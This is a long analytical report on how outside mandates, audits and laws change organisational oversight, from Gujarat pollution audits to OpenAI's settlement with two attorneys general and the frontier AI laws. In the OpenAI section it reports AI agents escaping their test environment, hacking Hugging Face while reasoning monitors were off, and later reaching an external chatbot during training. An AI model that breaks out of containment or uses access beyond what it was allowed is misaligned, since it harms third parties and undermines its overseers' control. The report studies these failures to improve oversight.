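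The sequence looks like layering. The 2012 order required a programme and an assessor, the 2020 order added a protected committee and personal liability, and the 2023 proposal would have added a veto over launches. Each step responded to a weakness the agency said it had found in the previous one. The assessor had no power to stop anything, but its reports were part of the case for the 2023 proposal. However, eleven years passed between the first order and the proposed veto, and Meta could contest every step.

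If the FTC's allegations are right, the case also gives some support to those who expect decoupling. But the allegations are one side's account of a dispute, and there is no similar company without a privacy committee to compare with Meta. The clearest lesson is that an assessor selected by Facebook still reported faults that the company would have preferred to keep quiet. The FTC's right to approve and remove the assessor may explain why.

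### Auditors and inspectors from outside

Since 1996, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the company being checked full control over the auditor, even though the other rules look strict. Auditors need technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, and none may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state pollution board can ban an auditor who files a false report and can close a plant that submits no audit.

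In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the honesty of third-party pollution audits by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without seeming too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

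The low price of audits helps to explain this. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (around $480 at the time), which was often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors evidently invented their figures. The audit system was fully in place but did not produce the information it was meant to, and the pollution board regarded the reports as unreliable and gave them little attention.

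The researchers worked with the board on an experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
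- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system. These firms reported more honestly under the new system even though their staff, equipment and history were the same. This is some of the clearest evidence in the field against inertia as an explanation for poor oversight. The auditors already knew how to do the work, and they did it once they no longer lost customers for reporting honestly.

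About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The board's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when pollution was slightly above the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and better information changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely.

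The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the fall, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings, which they think were genuine. They also introduced the changes as a package, so exactly how much each one contributed is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The study also covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the engineers who check them might eventually start to collude.

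California sent state inspectors, rather than private auditors, to randomly selected workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not inspected. Random selection matters because regulators usually visit workplaces that have just had accidents. Injuries there might well have fallen anyway, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

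Injuries were about 9% lower at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of compensating injured workers was 26% lower. Levine (2012) told Congress that his team had found no damage to sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or firms' chances of survival. These results do not contradict inertia theorists, who expect a firm to suffer when outsiders disturb its core. An inspection usually leads to guardrails and safer machines, which do not change a firm's mission or form of authority.

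The injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, so they leave out injuries that nobody claimed for. An inspection could conceivably make workers more willing to claim, which would hide some of the benefit, or make employers more eager to discourage claims, which would exaggerate it. The study also does not show how much of the improvement came from fixing the hazards inspectors found and how much from fear of another visit. Even so, random selection makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of strict and lenient employers would be. It shows that an ordinary mandate can make work safer without a disaster or a new committee, although injuries fell by only about a tenth.

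### Who appoints, who pays and who can stop the work

The six arrangements in these studies differ in who controls the check and in what can follow from it.

| Check | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can stop the work | Who sees the findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk committee | The bank | The bank | Managers and bank regulators | The board and regulators | No clear change in risk |
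| Diversity manager or committee | The employer | The employer | The employer | The employer | More women and Black men in management |
| Facebook's privacy assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | Facebook | The privacy committee and the FTC | Reported weaknesses; effect on privacy unknown |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board | The plant and the board | Frequent false reports |
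| Gujarat auditor, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The pollution board | The plant and the board | Far fewer false reports, less pollution |
| California inspector | The state | The state | The state | The state and the employer | 9% fewer injuries |

The two Gujarat systems offer the clearest comparison. The same board received the reports under both and had the same power to close plants, so neither the board nor its power can explain why auditors reported more honestly under one of them. The cause must be who chose and paid the auditors, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work. But the board's power to close plants probably explains why honest reporting led to less pollution. If the board had been unable to punish anyone, it would have received accurate figures, but pollution would have continued as before.

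Independent appointment seems to matter less for an internal officer than for an auditor. Employers picked and paid their own diversity managers, who still appear to have made a difference, perhaps because their bosses wanted them to succeed. An auditor, by contrast, has to report what the boss may not want known. Boeing's inspectors were in a similar position when they worked for the government but depended on the company for pay.

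The choice of who sees the findings matters most when that reader can act on them. Facebook's assessor could not stop a product, but it could report to an agency that had already obtained $5 billion from the company. A bank's risk committee reports mostly to the board that appointed it. Regulators can also read the committee's records, but this did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

A law that only requires an independent audit leaves most of these questions open. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo one every year from 2028, and OpenAI already uses outside evaluators. The Gujarat results suggest that, in both cases, it matters whether a company could replace an auditor who gave it a bad report and whether anyone would repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. Duflo and colleagues point out that a complicated client may need the same auditor for more than a year, because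 learning how it works is expensive. This probably applies to AI companies. A regulator could still assign the auditor for a fixed term and pay the fee from a levy on the whole industry.

Random rechecks would also be weaker with so few companies. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified readings on ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, had about an 11% chance of escaping every one. If Harrow's auditor falsified the results for all four of its launches in a year, the chance of escaping at the same recheck rate would be 41%. For the same protection as in Gujarat, a regulator would have to recheck more than 40% of the launches, and with so few it might as well recheck them all.

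### How far pollution, injuries and bank risk resemble a catastrophe

The studies that found the clearest benefits measured common, easily observed harms. A chimney emits particles every day, so an engineer who returns ten days later can check whether the auditor told the truth. Injuries are less regular, but several hundred workplaces have enough of them for researchers to detect a 9% difference. Managers also see these harms often enough to learn what reduces them.

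Bank risk is closer to catastrophe risk, because a bank can look healthy for years and then fail within days. Share prices offer some warning, but they reflect the losses investors expect to bear, which can be much smaller than the public's. A dangerous bank's shares may stay fairly steady if investors expect a government rescue. The Dodd-Frank study found no clear effect, which may therefore mean that the committees did nothing, or that they reduced a danger share prices do not capture.

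Comparing organisations with and without a safety committee is not a practical way to find out whether committees prevent rare disasters. Suppose each AI company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and an effective safety committee would halve that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years with a committee and as many without one, which would take about 470 years with ten companies in each group.

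The Gujarat design could still check whether auditors report their findings honestly, since a second team can rerun the same tests on the same model, but it could not show whether the tests cover the right dangers. If both teams used a test that missed a serious fault, their results would still agree. This problem, known as means–ends decoupling, was minor in Gujarat because scientists already knew how to measure the pollutants.

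A regulator can test auditors on dangers that have not yet happened by creating a harmless example. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat because pollution there already varied enough. A regulator could plant a known fault in a copy of one of Harrow's models and give it to the auditor along with the real ones. An auditor who did not report the fault would have either missed it through incompetence or carelessness, or found it and dishonestly kept quiet. Harrow's own committee could take the same test a week before a launch date, to show whether it would vote to hold back a model. Neither test would help with faults that nobody had yet imagined.

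## OpenAI under the conditions set by two attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can stop a launch, which Facebook's privacy committee and outside assessor could not do. Agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to keep the committee and its powers. The attorneys general had authority over OpenAI because its founders had set it up as a charity ten years earlier, and neither was enforcing an AI safety law.

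### What the two states could refuse

By 2024 OpenAI wanted to drop most of that inheritance. If it failed to do so within two years, investors in its October 2024 funding round could demand their money back, in effect turning their equity into debt. Altman later testified that shifting to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise as much as OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit when he said this, and OpenAI had already raised billions under the old structure, though on terms that its newer investors would not accept for long.

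OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI needed each attorney general to promise not to object. An objection would probably have led to a lawsuit, which could have outlasted the investors' deadline.

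In 2025 OpenAI changed its plan so that the business would become a public benefit corporation still controlled by the nonprofit. Jennings's office credits her and Bonta with prompting the change, but OpenAI was also under pressure from a lawsuit by Musk and from critics who had petitioned Bonta to intervene. OpenAI (2025) answered the petition in a letter to Bonta, maintaining that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. The attorneys general had more leverage than the other critics because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it closed the deal. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the conversion, called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission, in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

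### The terms of the memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, contains most of the terms, and Delaware's conditions largely match them. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company through a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Yet the Foundation owns only about 26% of the company, a stake that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at $130 billion.

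The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, in most cases, create new shares that carry votes for directors. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors cannot remove the foundation in this way, but the foundation's board can give up the Class N shares.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". An ordinary public benefit corporation lets its directors balance profit against the public benefit, so this clause changes the purpose that OpenAI's directors must serve. Its scope depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. Directors choosing between releasing a model in March and in June could treat the date as a question of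 safety, competition or both. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a later review of the agreements, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which issues are safety issues.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to Bonta but has not published it.

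According to the memorandum, the committee already had the authority to halt a release before the attorneys general set their conditions, and the nonprofit's board had defined the committee's role in a resolution of 15 September 2024. The same board could presumably have withdrawn these powers with another resolution. The memorandum turned an internal rule into a promise to the state. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. But under the memorandum, material changes to the committee's authority require only advance notice to the attorney general.

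The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit board. It did not require that director to know about AI safety or join the committee.

Bonta must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and OpenAI pays for any experts he hires to review it. To stop a change, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court. His office is also entitled to quarterly meetings with senior people at the company and to "timely information" about its operations.

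### How the committee and the board worked in the first year

The best public evidence about the committee is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had held up others by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony from the transcript and counts it in OpenAI's favour. This gives the testimony some extra weight, because one of the group's authors, Tyler Whitmer, is also among the lawyers suing OpenAI and four other AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

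Kolter's account sets his committee apart from the other bodies described so far, most of which have no record of delaying anything. But he was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter said the delays were "requested", so it is also unclear what would have happened if the company had refused. The delays may have come before October 2025. If so, the committee was already getting models delayed without the settlement.

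The rest of the foundation's board is less independent of the company. It has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. When they supervise the company as foundation directors, they largely review decisions that they or their colleagues made as company directors. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. It also requires annual training, given with help from the company's chief compliance officer, to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duty is to the mission.

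Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training models from human feedback, joined only the foundation's board on 9 September 2026. His appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the late-October deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign document, complains that OpenAI did the minimum "at the last minute". The complaint about the minimum is fairer than the one about timing, because two separate directors out of 11 cannot outvote the other nine. They can still ask questions, record objections and, in Kolter's case, lead a committee with its own powers.

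The report card appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations that had asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal. Several of the report card's other claims need correcting or qualifying. The memorandum does not mention staff for the safety committee, although the report card claims that it requires the foundation to staff the committee properly. The memorandum requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides what the foundation needs.

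Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone working full-time on overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. If the committee is short of staff, the foundation's board could demand more. If it has not, the reason would be either that it is satisfied or that nine directors are reluctant to make demands of a company they also run. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". Most large foundations fit that description, but it omits the role of overseeing the company, which the attorneys general had fought to preserve.

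### Safety teams and the wording of the mission

The report card accuses OpenAI of dismantling four safety teams since it restructured, but the report card's longer account spreads the closures over roughly two years, and at least two came well before the settlement. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*).

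Kolter gave OpenAI's account in court, saying that other teams took over some of the research of the two best-known groups, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered his testimony, report that about 200 people worked on safety. Kolter also listed a preparedness team, which, according to the report card, OpenAI dissolved just before the July attack on Hugging Face. He testified in May, so both statements could be true, but his testimony does not confirm the closure.

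A company can close a team and still do that team's work well elsewhere, so the number of teams is weak evidence either way. The memorandum does not mention safety teams, so OpenAI can rearrange its safety staff without telling Bonta. The committee would keep the same written powers but depend on different people for its information. Caputo raised a similar worry about the 2024 arrangement, in which the chief executive appointed the group that advised the board.

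The report card also claims that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission" during the restructuring. The wording of the mission matters more at OpenAI than it would at most companies, because directors may consider only the mission on safety issues. The memorandum defined the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and required the company to adopt it. Jennings's office described that mission as making sure everyone gains from artificial general intelligence, and included the technology's "safe development and distribution."

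Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on this point and found no public change to the mission since. The accusation seems to concern the wording of a mission statement outside the company's charter. That wording may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not alter the directors' legal duty. Changing the mission in the charter would require the foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to Bonta.

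### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Staff could have prevented it at several points. On 27 June they traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack began two days later. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had discovered it.

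By September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee had any say over the tests. It had announced only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. If nobody told the committee, it lacked information, which a larger staff or a duty to report incidents might fix. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger or did not want to interfere, and more information alone would not have helped.

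The attack also exposed a limit in the committee's best-defined power, which is to halt a release. That power protects customers and the public from a finished model, but these agents did their damage during a test, before there was anything to release. The committee also oversees development, and its approval right may cover dangerous tests, depending on the unpublished contract. This is a case of drift, because a rule about releases made more sense when models could do little harm while they were still inside the company.

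OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, was also out of date. The framework, which sets out how the company decides when a model is safe enough, dated from April 2025. It did not mention that the foundation and the company were now separate, or that the committee could stop a deployment. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI classified a forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical hacking abilities before the framework specified safeguards for such a model. In August the company promised to update the framework and took steps to slow its training in the meantime. It resumed its largest training run on 28 August.

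In response to the attack, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, limited internet access, increased monitoring and brought in outside security advisers. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing similar incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency.

The new protections worked only partly. According to California's later complaint, an agent escaped from its test environment during a training run on 20 September and reached an external chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took days, but people were slow to use their power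 to stop the run.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the attack on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own technical report. The memorandum did not require either document. It also does not require OpenAI to have outsiders test its models, so the company's agreements with outside evaluators go beyond the settlement. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because the pollution board could close a plant. OpenAI's evaluators could have a similar influence if their findings went straight to the committee, which can hold back a model, but the memorandum does not guarantee that the committee will receive them directly.

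### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates this to September, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. Both may be right, because the state refers to more than one subpoena. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026.

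The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. OpenAI's safety promises have thus become evidence against it, much as the Mississippi power company's rule against nepotism did in 1986. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit.

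The complaint makes two legal claims. One is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a claim for breach of the memorandum.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not appear in the complaint's caption, and news reports do not list it as a separate claim. It could still play a role, because breaking another statute may also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but in this suit he is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

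If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in about four minutes. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the other remedies would probably matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court order requiring it to test and develop its models safely.

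The state is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which the settlement had left in charge of overseeing the company's safety. A finding against the foundation could push its directors to supervise tests more closely, but it might also make them more cautious about recording what they know.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, the quarterly meetings and "timely information" in the memorandum did not give Bonta what he needed when something went wrong. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. He objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for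 a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which supports Pusateri's point, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

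### What the settlement caused and what the attack caused

The three-part test gives a different result for each change:

| Change | Formal structure | Decision rights | Known effect on decisions | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation control through Class N shares | New company and share class | Foundation keeps its power over the company's board | None reported | Settlement |
| Safety-only duty for company directors | New charter clause | Directors must serve a different purpose on safety | Unknown | Settlement |
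| Committee's power to halt releases | Committee already existed | Same power, harder to withdraw | Two formal requests for delay, dates unknown | OpenAI's own earlier decision |
| Second separate foundation director | New appointment | One more independent vote among 11 | Too early to judge | Settlement, perhaps also the attack |
| Notice to the attorneys general | New duty | No veto | None reported | Settlement |
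| Stricter isolation and monitoring of tests | New procedures | No known change | Faster detection in September, slow response | Attack |
| Disclosure of incidents | New procedure | No change | More incidents made public, though far from all | Attack |

The attack cannot explain the two delays, because Kolter testified about them two months before it happened. The settlement set the deadline for a second separate director, but the attack may have influenced whom OpenAI chose. The directors OpenAI added in July ran financial businesses and joined both boards. After the attack became public, OpenAI appointed Christiano, a safety researcher. One appointment is too little to prove a connection, and OpenAI may have been talking to him for months.

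By a strict reading of the definitions, the settlement produced little fundamental change. The foundation already controlled the business before 2025, and the committee could already stop a release. The safety-only duty is the best candidate for a fundamental change, but nobody outside OpenAI can point to a decision that it altered. But this reading undervalues what Jennings and Bonta achieved, because it compares an organisation before and after a mandate and so leaves out any change for the worse that the mandate prevented. The right comparison is with OpenAI's first plan. Without Jennings and Bonta, the nonprofit would probably have become a wealthy grantmaker with no power over the models.

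The attorneys general did not preserve the old cap on investors' returns, which had limited how much the company's owners could gain from taking risks. Not For Private Gain considers the surviving safeguards notably weaker than those of the original structure. It did not list any of the commitments as clearly broken, but it marked three as "potentially noncompliant": the safety-only duty, the resources for the foundation and the independence of most directors.

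Path dependence gave outsiders leverage over OpenAI, although these debates usually cite it as the reason outsiders cannot change a company. Because the founders set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015, two state attorneys general, Bonta and Jennings, had a claim on its structure a decade later, when it was far too valuable to start again. They could not have made the same demands of Meta or Google, which were never charities. Their leverage was greatest before they agreed not to object to the restructuring, when OpenAI still needed that agreement. Since then they have had to rely on notice from the company, meetings and the courts.

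The lawsuit could restore some of that leverage. If the state won, a judge could order specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court by ignoring them. Such an order would cover the period before release, when the attack happened and when the committee's authority is least clear.

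## What AI companies changed when frontier AI laws took effect

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable models, including Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike the attorneys general's settlement with OpenAI, these laws apply whether or not a company began as a charity.

Only two of the four main laws had taken effect by December 2026. The EU AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both start on 1 January 2027, but Illinois has postponed its main duties for another year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds the three state laws so similar that a company ready for California's and New York's will need only modest adjustments for Illinois's.

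| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
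| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California requires inside a company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets risk thresholds, reviews test results before a release, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Another is the "internal governance practices" it uses to ensure that staff carry out the rest. The statute does not specify what those practices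 must be, who must approve a release or which test results should prevent one.

SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company choose them. Suppose Harrow's framework requires six weeks of testing before each launch, and Harrow launches a model after four. Harrow has broken its framework, and the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework had required only "testing as appropriate", four weeks would probably have been lawful. Harrow can also rewrite the framework to require only four weeks. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it doesn't need outside approval.

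A large developer must also publish a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The report can come out on the day of release, so the public may not learn of a worrying result until customers already have the model.

The rules for staff do more to change who learns about safety problems. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. Directors at AI companies usually depend on the chief executive's staff for information about safety, as OpenAI's did in 2023, so the reports give them a source that the chief executive does not control.

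The channel is only for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem has no right to use it, though general state law still protects whistleblowers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Both amounts are small compared with OpenAI's revenue.

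The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill and said that it "does a little, not enough".

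### When the Illinois law starts, and who chooses its auditors

Published summaries differ on when companies must start complying with SB 315. National Law Review gives 2028 as the start date for incident reports, transparency reports and staff protections, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 for staff protections.

The statute supports the earlier date. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the safety framework and the audit from 1 January 2028, and a disclosure statement, which each large developer must file with the state, from 1 January 2027. The act sets no separate date for incident reports or staff protections, so both start when it takes effect, on 1 January 2027. Transparency reports seem to start then too. A large developer's report must summarise assessments under its safety framework,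 which Illinois will not require until a year later, but companies that already have a framework for California can use that one.

The main addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm, which must check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency and has followed its own framework. Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, without redactions, and must assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

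This design meets only part of the standard set by the pollution experiment in Gujarat. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. It can hire a different firm after a critical report, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. Gujarat's auditors often filed false reports under similar terms. Publication may make Illinois auditors more careful, since outsiders can compare a favourable report with what happens later.

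Illinois could fix the appointment problem by assigning the auditors and paying them from the administrative fees that the act already requires from large developers. But even an independent auditor would check only compliance, not whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Under the EU act, a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has been able to fine a developer and make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 lets any official order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It would be a fundamental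 change if the Commission did this against a company's wishes, because the company would no longer have the final say over its own product.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, report on each model to the AI Office and make particular people responsible for overseeing risk. With some exceptions, they must also let independent outsiders evaluate their models.

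OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta still has to obey the act but must show its compliance in some other way.

These choices don't fit well with the view that companies adopt whatever looks respectable. Meta could easily have signed the code if it had expected to ignore it, so its managers probably thought that the code would be a burden. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter suggests that this chapter was less of a burden than the others, at least for a company that had already drafted its own safety framework.

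### What companies had before the laws

All five companies had published at least a draft framework before SB 53 existed. In the statute, the legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry practice, but it criticised their reporting as inconsistent and sometimes insufficient.

| Company | First published framework | Final say over releases before SB 53 | EU code | SaferAI score, July 2025 |
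|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Signed | 35% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Company leadership, but a board committee could halt a release | Signed | 33% |
| Google | May 2024 | Management of Google and Alphabet | Signed | 20% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Management under Mark Zuckerberg | Refused | 22% |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Elon Musk | Signed the safety chapter only | 18% |

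The scores come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that compared the companies' risk management with established practice in other dangerous industries. It rated none of them better than weak. The scores mainly reflect what companies had written down, so Meta could score slightly higher than Google without being more careful in practice. They are most useful as a baseline, because the same test should now give higher scores if SB 53 and the EU code improved the frameworks.

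SB 53 did not require any of the five companies to change who had the final say. At xAI and Meta, for example, one man can still decide to release a model, provided his company publishes the required documents and follows them.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote an additional framework in response to the new laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In February 2026, it withdrew the voluntary policy's commitment to pause development.

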